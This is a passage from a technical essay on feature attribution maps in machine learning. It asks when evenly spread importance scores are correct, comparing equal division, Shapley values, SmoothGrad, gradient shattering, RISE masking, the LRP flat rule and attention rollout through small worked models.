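Stability and fidelity can improve together. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of an input. Yeh and colleagues tested it on three collections of images, averaging their results over 50 images at a time. On handwritten digits, it reduced the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For integrated gradients, max-sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52.

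Fidelity improved less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, for example, smoothing reduced the infidelity of integrated gradients only from 16.03 to 15.90. Yeh and colleagues' theorem also guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the map fluctuates much more than the model's output does.

They then varied the amount of smoothing on the digits, widening the range of altered copies twentyfold. Max-sensitivity fell as the range grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The most stable maps were not the most faithful, so a developer who chose the amount of smoothing by stability alone would use too much.

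A function of two inputs, a and b, from the same paper shows why some smoothing helps. Let d be the difference between a and b, rounded down to a whole number. The output is max(a, b) − d/2 if d is even and min(a, b) + (d + 1)/2 if d is odd. The function is continuous, but its gradient switches between a and b in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), as if b had no effect, but at (20, 12.1) the gradient is (0, 1).

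Yet raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), and this even map predicts the increase correctly, since 0.5 × 4 = 2. Smoothing produces an even map here because the output depends equally on both inputs over a wide area. Model A has the same gradient everywhere, so smoothing leaves it at (3, 0, 0, 0). Equal division would produce an even map in both cases, because it averages over features rather than over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does.

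### The axioms that equal division meets

The argument from axioms comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what it earns together. A game assigns a worth v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. For an attribution map, the players are the features. The worth of a set of features is the output when those features have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, minus the output for the reference input. If N is the set of all n features, v(N) is the total that completeness requires a method to divide.

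Four axioms matter here:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N). This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payoff.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs in the separate games.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

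Shapley proved that only the Shapley value meets all four axioms. Dimitrov and Sun (2025), in *Blend-in fairness and equal split*, note that equal division breaks only the null player axiom. It is efficient because n shares of v(N)/n add up to v(N). It is symmetric because every player receives the same share, and additive because the total of two combined games is the sum of their totals.

Spreading importance evenly satisfies three of the four axioms, but it fails the only one that requires a method to assign zero importance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

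### Null players and nullifying players

Equal division also has its own complete set of axioms. Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, replaced the null player axiom with one that gives nothing to a nullifying player, meaning a player whose presence reduces the worth of any coalition to zero. Together with efficiency, symmetry and additivity, this axiom singles out equal division, just as the null player axiom singles out the Shapley value.

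The proof starts with a game in which one coalition T has a worth of c and every other coalition has a worth of zero. If T does not include everyone, every coalition containing a player outside T has a worth of zero, so that player is nullifying and receives nothing. The full group's worth is also zero, so by efficiency and symmetry each member of T receives nothing too. If T includes everyone, all players are symmetric and each receives c/n. Every game is a sum of games like these, so additivity gives each player v(N)/n, whatever the worths of the smaller coalitions.

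The simple games are slightly different for the Shapley value. Every coalition that contains T has a worth of c, so the players outside T are null and the members of T share c equally. The worths of smaller coalitions then remain in the result.

For a model, those smaller coalitions provide the evidence of what each feature does. The nullifying player axiom can also lead to the wrong attribution for the most important feature. Suppose a lending model computes f(x) = x₁·x₂·(1 − x₃), where x₁ stands for sufficient income, x₂ for a good repayment record and x₃ for a fraud flag. An applicant has all three, and the reference input is (0, 0, 0). The output is 0 for both the applicant and the reference input.

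The flag is a nullifying player because the output is 0 whenever it is present. The axiom therefore requires its attribution to be 0, and equal division gives the blank map (0, 0, 0). Without the flag, however, the application would have scored 1. The Shapley values are (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), where the flag's value is negative because it lowered the output.

*Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) characterises a compromise, the equal surplus division value. Each player first receives what they could earn alone, and all players then share the remainder equally. This rule gives the correct map for Model A, where x₁ alone contributes 3 and nothing remains to be shared. But it fails when features interact. If a model with four features computes f(x) = x₁·x₂, no feature produces any output alone, so each receives a quarter of the output, including x₃ and x₄, which have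 no effect. A developer who tested the rule only on additive models would miss this failure.

### Rules between equal division and the Shapley value

Economists have also studied mixtures of the two rules. The egalitarian Shapley values, which Reinoud Joosten introduced in 1996, give each player

α × (equal share) + (1 − α) × (Shapley value)

for some α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the map for Model A is (1.875, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375). Its infidelity for single removals is 0.42, a quarter of the even map's 1.69. Mixing therefore reduces the error, but each inert feature still receives a fraction α of an equal share, so only α = 0 satisfies the null player axiom.

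Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) propose a weaker axiom in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*. If player i is null in a game that is added to an existing one, null player neutrality allows i's payoff to change, but the change may depend only on the added game's total, not on how the other players produce it. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that efficiency, symmetry, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and this axiom together allow all the mixtures above, with α as any real number.

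α can also be negative. If α is −1, the map for Model A becomes (5.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75), in which three features that do nothing appear to have lowered the output. Neutrality ensures that a rule treats null players consistently, but does not determine what they receive. The stronger null player axiom forces α to be 0, so null players receive nothing.

### Why people pay null players

Many people would reject the null player axiom when dividing money. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked participants to divide earnings among three recipients. The participants received a fixed payment for each decision, so they had no stake in the result. In one game, recipients 1 and 2 earned $60 together, with or without recipient 3, and any other pair earned nothing. Recipient 3 was therefore a null player.

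On average, recipient 3 received $11.34 when the recipients had earned their positions in a quiz and $13.00 when positions were assigned at random. An equal share would have been $20. In a third version, about imaginary musicians and with amounts ten times as large, the null player received $95.44 of $600. Across all the games, the average divisions were close to an egalitarian Shapley value that gave the Shapley value a weight of 0.37 in the first two versions and 0.61 in the third. In Model A, a weight of 0.37 would give x₁ a score of 1.58 and each inert feature 0.47.

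d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, confirmed that people pay null players. In their second experiment, 74 online workers divided gold among three video-game characters. In the games with a null player, only 11% of the divisions gave that player nothing. However, egalitarian Shapley values described most of the choices poorly, because people paid a lot of attention to what each character could earn alone. de Clippel and Rozen could not have detected this, since nobody in their games could earn anything alone.

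The workers also violated additivity. Raising what each character could earn alone by the same amount, without changing any other worth, should not have affected the division, but it did in about 42% of comparisons. The story may also have influenced them. One participant remarked that players of such games usually split their loot evenly. Paying null players therefore seems to be a common habit, but no single formula describes it well.

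Dimitrov and Sun take the first of these experiments as a reason to look for principles that support equal division. They suggest that people in some cultures would rather blend in with a group than stand out. Their blend-in fairness axiom applies to games in which merging separate coalitions never reduces what they earn. It requires a player to receive the same payoff in two such games if, from that player's point of view, the games differ only in what the player could earn alone and in which of the other players has which role.

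In Dimitrov and Sun's example, a foreign investor could earn 140 alone in one game and 130 in the other, while two domestic investors swap roles. Equal division pays the foreign investor 86.67 in both games. The Shapley value pays 195 in one and 191.67 in the other, because it counts what the investor could earn alone. Dimitrov and Sun prove that blend-in fairness, additivity and weakened forms of the other Shapley axioms together lead to equal division. It may be reasonable to ignore what each person could earn alone, but an attribution map should describe, among other things, the effect a feature has on the model by itself.

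### Sharing money and describing a function

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues list several ethical reasons for giving a null player a share. People may have a claim to one because they are in need, are vulnerable or simply belong to the group. Without such claims, the null player axiom could justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. None of these reasons applies to a pixel or a table column, which has no needs and is no worse off with a score of zero.

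Dividing money also determines how much each player has. If a group decides to give a null player $20, that player then has $20, so the decision may be generous or unfair but cannot be inaccurate. Giving x₂ a score of 0.75 in Model A does not change what x₂ contributes. The output is 3 with or without x₂, so the score is wrong even if the rule behind it is fair.

A defender of equal division could reply, with some justification, that Shapley values are also a rule for sharing money, and that researchers who use them for attribution have already accepted some conventions about fairness. In the model f(x) = x₁·x₂, the output is 1 only if both features are present, and no experiment could show that each contributed exactly half. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, which is a convention. Meeting all four axioms also does not guarantee a useful map, since the impossibility theorems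 of Bilodeau and colleagues cover Shapley values.

But no convention is needed to decide how much importance to assign an inert feature, such as x₂ in Model A. The model's four features can be present or absent in 16 combinations. These form eight pairs that differ only in x₂, and the output is the same for both combinations in each pair.

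## Models for which an even map is correct

Like equal division, methods whose results depend on what each feature does can return equal scores, and sometimes those scores are right.

### Sums and averages

The simplest case is a weighted sum such as Model B, whose map gives each of its four features a score of 0.75. A reader who knows that the output for the reference input is 0 can use the map to predict the output for all 16 combinations of present and absent features by adding the scores of the features that are present.

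When a model weights its inputs equally, whether its integrated gradients map is even depends on the input. Suppose a model averages four ratings, and the reference input is four zeros. For the ratings (3, 3, 3, 3), integrated gradients gives each rating 0.75. For (5, 1, 1, 1), it gives (1.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), because the first rating contributed more to the average. The plain gradient is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) in both cases, because raising any rating by one point raises the average by a quarter of a point. Both maps of (5, 1, 1, 1) are correct, although only the gradient map is even.

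### Parity and duplicated features

When features interact, equal scores can be correct and still leave out most of what the model does. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For three bits, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the reference input (0, 0, 0), switching the bits on one at a time moves the output from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again. The first bit switched on adds 1, the second subtracts 1 and the third adds 1. Each bit is first, second and third equally often across the possible orders, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1 + 1)/3, or ⅓. The symmetry axiom leads to the same answer without the calculation, because the three bits are interchangeable.

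The average of three bits has the same Shapley values as their parity. Removing one bit lowers the average from 1 to ⅔, as the map suggests, but it lowers the parity from 1 to 0. Removing another bit brings the parity back to 1. If the bits are coin flips, someone who knows all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. The bits determine the parity only jointly, which a list with one number per bit can't show.

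An input of four bits, all equal to 1, has parity 0, the same as the reference input. The contributions of +1, −1, +1 and −1 cancel, so the Shapley map is blank, even though flipping any single bit would change the output.

Attribution methods can disagree about duplicated features. Suppose a lending model outputs 1 if either of two columns shows sufficient income, and both do. Removing one column doesn't change the output, so a method that removes features one at a time returns the map (0, 0). The Shapley values are (½, ½), because whichever column is added first contributes 1, the other contributes 0, and the values average over both orders. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) describe this ambiguity in *Do Explanations Explain?* and suggest that equal importance may be the more desirable answer.

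Single removals show whether the output would change if one column alone were missing, which an engineer needs to know before deleting a column. Shapley values are more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses income at all, since the blank map would wrongly suggest that it does not.

The table compares four models that each take three features and output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the reference input.

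| Model | Shapley values | Scores from single removals | Output with two features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Parity | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Maximum (duplicates) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Product | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Every map in the table is correct by its method's definition. The Shapley values are the same for all four models, and single removals give the same results for parity and the product.

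A model can also use two identical data columns differently. If it uses only the first, the correct map is (1, 0), and an even map would be wrong.

Khakzar and colleagues tested how attribution methods treat duplicates in a real image classifier. They started from an image of random noise and optimised two patches until either patch alone gave nearly the same classifier output as both together. They then measured the correlation between the two patches' total scores across images. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, had the highest correlation, at 0.70. But it also gave substantial credit to patches optimised to have almost no effect. They therefore warn that a method may credit both duplicates only because it credits everything. Equal scores for duplicates are good evidence for a method only if it also gives no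 credit to features that have no effect.

### Why image gradients are speckled

Anyone can calculate the correct attribution map for a model with three features, but image classifiers are too complicated for that, and researchers disagree about whether their speckled gradient maps are correct. A gradient by definition accurately describes the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, so the disagreement is about whether the pixels with large gradients matter to the prediction.

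*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) reviews three hypotheses. The first is that the maps are accurate because the network does use pixels scattered across the image. The second is that the gradients are discontinuous. Networks built from ReLU and max pooling are piecewise linear, so their gradients can jump between nearby images for no meaningful reason. The third is saturation, where the output has levelled off near the input and important features have small gradients. Saturation can more easily explain why an important region looks faint than why an unimportant one looks bright.

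The first two hypotheses come partly from *SmoothGrad* (2017), in which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues said that nobody could tell in advance which was right. They favoured the hypothesis that gradients fluctuate. In one example, they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the derivatives for one pixel varied considerably even though the classifier stayed correct throughout. The example covers only a single pixel, but it shows that a gradient can be a poor guide to how a classifier responds even to nearly identical images.

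Kim and colleagues tried to refute the view that even maps describe the model correctly. They replaced the top left 10 by 10 pixels of every 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed. The random corner could not help with classification, but the gradient maps still gave it non-zero scores.

The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class, but not that the network ignored those pixels. Kim and colleagues measured the attribution on the corner with the same random patch in every image, so training did little to make the network insensitive to it. If changing the patch would have changed the output, the gradients described the network correctly. Kim and colleagues also caution that not all noise in the maps need come from irrelevant features.

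Their own explanation is that networks do not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A background feature passes through a ReLU whenever its input is positive, and the gradient can then flow back to the background pixels. To support this, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and blocked activations inside the network in random order. Blocking the object's activations reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than blocking the background's. Yet in the examples they inspected, the network's filters let background and object features through about equally often. They left measuring how often background features pass through for later work.

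The map could still be correct under this explanation. If background features pass through the whole network and have a small effect on the output, small scores for the background are correct. Kim and colleagues' results are evidence against the map only if its scores exaggerate that effect.

### A test with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other always contained the same meaningless pattern. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks still highlighted both blocks.

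This is stronger evidence against reading the map as truthful than the random corner provides, because Shah and colleagues checked the effect of removing the block. But they report only predictions, so the underlying scores may still have changed.

Shah and colleagues then trained networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradients for an image highlight both the place where the evidence appears in that image and the places where it appears in other images. They call this feature leakage.

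A simplified version of their data shows why an attribution map can be both even and correct. Each input has ten numbers, all 0 except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the class. The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every input correctly. If x₃ is 1, the gradient is still (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), an even map over the five places where evidence could appear. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros attributes the whole output to x₃. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since changing x₁ would affect the output as much as changing x₃, but only x₃ contributed to this output.

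Shah and colleagues found the same equal gradients in ordinary networks with one hidden layer, and proved that they can also arise in the infinite-width limit. Every value in the gradient is accurate, but a reader who treats it as a map of the evidence in one image will misread it.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training often removes much of the speckle, so the speckle does not come from the gradient method alone. On CIFAR-10, Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the Gini index for integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by only 0.57%. Penalising the absolute size of the weights, a standard way to make a model simpler, raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. On handwritten digits, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and the weight penalty raised it by 0.004.

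Their theory explains the effect in networks with a single layer. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε can lower the correct class's score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. Every weight therefore has a cost, and training tends to shrink the weights of features whose association with the class is weaker than ε. The map becomes more concentrated because the model stops using weak features. The ordinary model did use them, so its more even map was correct.

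*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It analyses a close relative of adversarial training in the limit of large datasets, wide networks and weak attacks. Among the most accurate classifiers, this method selects one that balances low complexity against a small average sum of absolute partial derivatives. Equally accurate classifiers can therefore differ in how concentrated their gradient maps are. On CIFAR-10, training against weak attacks gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training but sparser gradients.

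The type of attack also matters. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity when they limited the Euclidean length of the whole alteration instead of the change to each pixel. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can move the output of either Model A or Model B by 0.3. An attacker limited to a total Euclidean length of 0.1 can still move Model A by 0.3, by changing only x₁, but can move Model B by only 0.15. Model B, which spreads its weights evenly, is therefore more robust against the second attacker. A concentrated map after adversarial training thus partly reflects the attack that the developers chose.

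Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report newer figures for plain gradients in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68; pure noise would have an index of about 0.41. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, though the attacks used in training were much weaker. Accuracy fell far more than in Chalasani and colleagues' experiment, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

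Evidence that does not depend on attribution maps also suggests that adversarial training changes what a network uses. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) altered the textures of photographs while largely preserving the shapes. Of the Tiny ImageNet pictures that each network had classified correctly before the change, an ordinary network still recognised 7% and adversarially trained ones between 15% and 21%. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the difference, because a network deliberately undertrained to match the lower accuracy of some adversarially trained ones also recognised only 7%. The adversarially trained networks relied more on outlines, which occupy fewer pixels than textures do, and their maps followed the outlines.

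These results partly support the view that the speckled maps are accurate. The same method gives different maps for networks that behave differently, so the speckle depends at least partly on the network. But adversarial training also discourages abrupt changes in the output near the training images, so it would reduce speckle even if the scattered pixels had never mattered and fluctuating gradients caused the speckle.

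Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked pixels, but their results do not settle the question either. For plain gradients, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. A large rise would have suggested that the ordinary networks' maps were mostly meaningless, so the small one is evidence against that, but only weak evidence because the scores come from different networks.

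Recent papers still disagree about whether to smooth gradient maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels and that smoothing the map makes it less faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeats the opposing view, that abrupt variations in the gradient are often artefacts of piecewise linearity, and smooths them away. Both views can be right for different networks, or for different pixels in one network.

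An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can both classify the same photograph correctly, and their gradient maps can both be accurate even though the first is speckled and the second is concentrated. Whether evenness is a fault depends on the model and on what the map is meant to show about it.

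## How explanation methods come to spread importance evenly

Unlike equal division, most methods use information about individual features, but they can still spread importance over features that hardly matter. The cause is sometimes the network's gradients and sometimes a step that the method's designers included for practical reasons.

### Gradients that resemble noise

A model can have almost the same output as Model A, f(x) = 3·x₁, for every input and still have a very different gradient. Take

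f(x) = 3·x₁ + 0.001·[sin(3000·x₂) + sin(3000·x₃) + sin(3000·x₄)]

None of the last three features can change the output by more than 0.002, but their sine waves are steep, so the gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1) is (3, −2.93, −2.93, −2.93). In absolute value, each feature has between 24.8% and 25.5% of the total gradient. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros gives about (3, 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.0002), because the positive and negative slopes of the sine waves nearly cancel along the path.

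In a ReLU network, jumps in the gradient can have a similar effect. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these jumps depend on depth. They built networks with random weights, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and a single number as input and output, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

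Balduzzi and colleagues explain the correlation between the gradients at two inputs by counting paths through the network. Each path from the input to the output adds the product of its weights to the gradient if every neuron on it is active, meaning that its output is above zero. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the two gradients are correlated only through the paths that are active for both inputs. They assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both. Half of the neurons that are active for the first input are then also active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input has a probability of 1/2^L of being active for the second. This is also the correlation between the two gradients, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and practically zero for 50.

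Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline because they create paths that bypass the layer, and both inputs share those paths. In the simplest version, the bypass and the layer contribute equally to the variance of the gradient. The two inputs share all of the first contribution and half of the second, so the correlation still declines exponentially, falling by a quarter per layer to (3/4)^L after L layers. The decline becomes much slower with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread, and a factor β that shrinks what each layer adds. The correlation is then roughly 1/(β√L) in deep networks. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1.

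These correlations are between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels in one map. In a fully connected network with random weights, each pixel's weights are drawn separately, so even one layer makes neighbouring pixels' gradients uncorrelated and the map speckled. Depth makes the speckle differ between similar images, which is why SmoothGrad can reduce it by averaging the maps of altered copies of an image. If the noise in 50 such maps were completely uncorrelated, averaging would cut it to about a seventh.

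The proof covers only networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but trained networks still show it. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections, on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) lists gradient shattering among the problems found in geoscience applications. The networks in that study had only three and eight convolutional layers, so shattering may matter well before a network has 50 layers. However, noisy gradients do not prove that a network ignores the pixels concerned, as the dispute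 over speckled maps showed.

### Saturation and rescaling

A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a lot. If a classifier turns a score into a probability p with the usual S-shaped function, every gradient of the probability contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. On a fixed colour scale, the map for a very confident prediction would look blank, but each pixel's share of the total would stay the same because the factor multiplies every pixel's gradient equally.

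Saturation inside the network does change the shares. Suppose a model computes

f(x) = 3·min(2x₁, 1) + 0.001·(x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 3.003, and x₁ contributes 3 of that. But the first term stopped rising when x₁ reached 0.5, so the gradient is (0, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001). It gives x₁ no importance and divides all of it equally among the three features that barely matter. Integrated gradients avoids this error and gives (3, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), because half of its path lies where x₁ is below 0.5 and the first term is still rising.

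Someone who saw the raw gradients might notice that 0.001 is suspiciously small for an output of 3. Heatmap software usually hides this by stretching the scores to fill the colour scale, which makes 0.001 the brightest colour. In a large network, the remaining gradients would typically vary in size and sign, so the stretched map would be speckled.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that generate text about images. The method makes a heatmap of the image for every generated word and stretches each heatmap's values to the full range. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", the word "is" depends mostly on grammar, but after stretching, its map is as bright as the map for "dress". The method therefore weights the maps before adding them up. The weight is the word's largest gradient for any part of the image minus its largest gradient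 for any part of the text, or zero if the difference is negative. This restores some of the information about size that stretching discards.

### Random masking

Randomly removing parts of an input avoids gradients altogether, but it can produce an even map for another reason. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, propose a method that needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. The software draws a coarse grid and randomly decides which cells to keep. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges, shifts it by a random number of pixels and darkens the parts of the image that the mask removes. It then runs the classifier on many such images. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

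Sᵢ = average of f(masked input), given that feature i is kept

Suppose the method keeps each feature of Model A with probability one half and sets removed features to 0. Whenever it keeps x₁, the output is 3, so x₁ scores 3. When it keeps x₂, it also keeps x₁ half the time, so x₂ scores 1.5, as do x₃ and x₄. The map is (3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The scores add up to 7.5 although the output is 3, so the method is not complete.

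With n features, x₁'s score is still twice that of any other, but its share of the total is only 2/(n + 1). The table shows the effect of increasing n.

| Number of features | Share of x₁ | Share of each inert feature | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 49 | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 50,176 | 0.004% | 0.002% | 0.00002 |

In the last row, every pixel of a 224 by 224 image is a separate feature. The second row is closer to practice, because masks made from a 7 by 7 grid would remove whole cells. The method correctly ranks x₁ first in every row, but with many features the map is almost perfectly even by the Gini index.

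The evenness comes from a constant that the definition adds to every score. Let M be the average output over all masks and p the probability of keeping a feature. Let Dᵢ be the average output when feature i is kept minus the average when it is removed. The score is then

Sᵢ = M + (1 − p)·Dᵢ

For Model A, M is 1.5, D₁ is 3 and the other differences are 0. An inert feature therefore scores M, which depends on the whole model and not on that feature. Raising p makes the map more even. If the method kept 90% of the features, the inert ones would score 2.7.

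*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts removal methods by how they summarise the results. Single removals and Shapley values both subtract an output without the feature from an output with it, so a feature with no effect scores zero. RISE averages the outputs with the feature but doesn't subtract the outputs without it, so a feature with no effect can still score above zero.

*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports the offset in real maps. The scores ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 for one image and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another, so in both the lowest score was about 70% of the highest. No single threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones in both images, because every score in the second map was far above every score in the first.

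Hatakeyama and colleagues solve this by using Dᵢ itself as the score, which gives (3, 0, 0, 0) for Model A. They prove that a pixel scores exactly 0 if keeping or removing it never changes the output. The correction needs no extra runs of the classifier. It subtracts M from the original score and divides the result by 1 − p, so the order of the pixels stays the same, even when the software estimates the averages from a sample of masks.

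How much the offset matters therefore depends on how people use the map. It doesn't affect the deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues use, which removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records how fast the class probability falls. It also doesn't affect a heatmap whose color scale runs from the lowest score to the highest. But if an auditor added up the shares inside a watermark, the offset would mislead them almost as badly as equal division would.

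### The flat rule in relevance propagation

The flat rule replaces the proportional division in layer-wise relevance propagation with an equal one, so a neuron with k inputs passes 1/k of its relevance to each, regardless of the weights and input values. If Model A is a network with a single output neuron and four inputs, the flat rule gives (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), the same result as equal division.

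Spreading relevance evenly began as a workaround for older image classifiers, which first summarised small patches of an image as lists of numbers. Researchers often could not tell how much each pixel had contributed to a summary, so they spread a patch's relevance equally over its pixels. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) made this a deliberate choice for convolutional networks. Below a chosen layer, its method distributes relevance based only on which pixels each neuron is connected to, not on what the network computed.

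The flat rule's effect depends on how many inputs each neuron is connected to. Bach and colleagues warn that in a fully connected layer the heatmap is uniform and "meaningless", because every neuron is connected to every input. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small window. If the window is 11 by 11 pixels, the flat rule spreads the neuron's relevance evenly over 121 pixels, about 0.24% of a 224 by 224 image. The map is even inside the window but can still show which part of the image mattered.

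Applying the rule to several layers spreads relevance over a wider area. Suppose a neuron in a one-dimensional network has a relevance of 9, and each neuron is connected to three adjacent neurons in the layer below. The first step gives (3, 3, 3) and the second gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). The peak in the middle comes entirely from the overlapping windows and would be the same for any weights.

Practitioners mainly use the flat rule in the lowest layers, closest to the pixels. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies it only to the first convolutional layer, to smooth the map and to make the result independent of how the developers normalised the input.

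The second reason is that under the simplest proportional rule, the map depends on which pixel value counts as zero. This rule multiplies each input's value by its weight, so if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a black pixel always receives zero relevance. If the developers first subtract 0.5 from every value, mid-grey pixels receive zero instead. The network could give the same output in both cases by changing a constant, but the maps would differ. The flat rule ignores pixel values, so its map stays the same. Mamalakis and colleagues also list insensitivity to zero-valued inputs among the faults of explanation methods. Their comparison includes a version of relevance propagation that uses proportional rules in most of the network and the flat rule only at the bottom.

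Other rules besides the flat rule can produce a smooth map. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends smoother rules for lower layers because these layers are closest to the heatmap people see. It uses a rule that favours positive contributions over negative ones and still depends on the weights, whereas the flat rule ignores the weights to produce a steadier map.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the evidence. Spreading relevance over neighbouring pixels does little harm if the question is whether a classifier used the sheep or the grass, but it could hide the pattern if the classifier relies on fine leaf veins. A single decisive pixel in an 11 by 11 window would look no more important than the other 120.

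### Attention over many layers

After several layers of a transformer, each position contains a mixture of information from many tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single layer's attention weights no longer refer to the original words. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the layers. Let A be a layer's table of attention weights, where each row adds up to 1. Rollout replaces A with

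(A + I)/2

and multiplies the tables for all layers together. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the skip connection, which carries each token's information past the attention layer unchanged.

If attention is uniform over n tokens, every entry of A is 1/n. After L layers, the weight of a token on itself is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)/2^L

Each layer halves the amount by which this weight exceeds an equal share. With four tokens, the results are:

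| Layers | Weight on the token itself | Weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6250 | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.2969 | 0.2344 |
| 12 | 0.2502 | 0.2499 |

After 12 layers the map is almost perfectly even, although half of each table represents tokens passing straight through. When attention is uneven, repeated mixing still tends to make the maps for different tokens more alike, but not necessarily even.

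The result changes in models that generate text, where a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention equally over the tokens available to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so information from it accumulates in every later position. After 12 layers, rollout gives the first token about 92% of the weight in the last token's map. The map is highly concentrated even though attention is as even as the architecture allows, and it doesn't reflect what the words mean.

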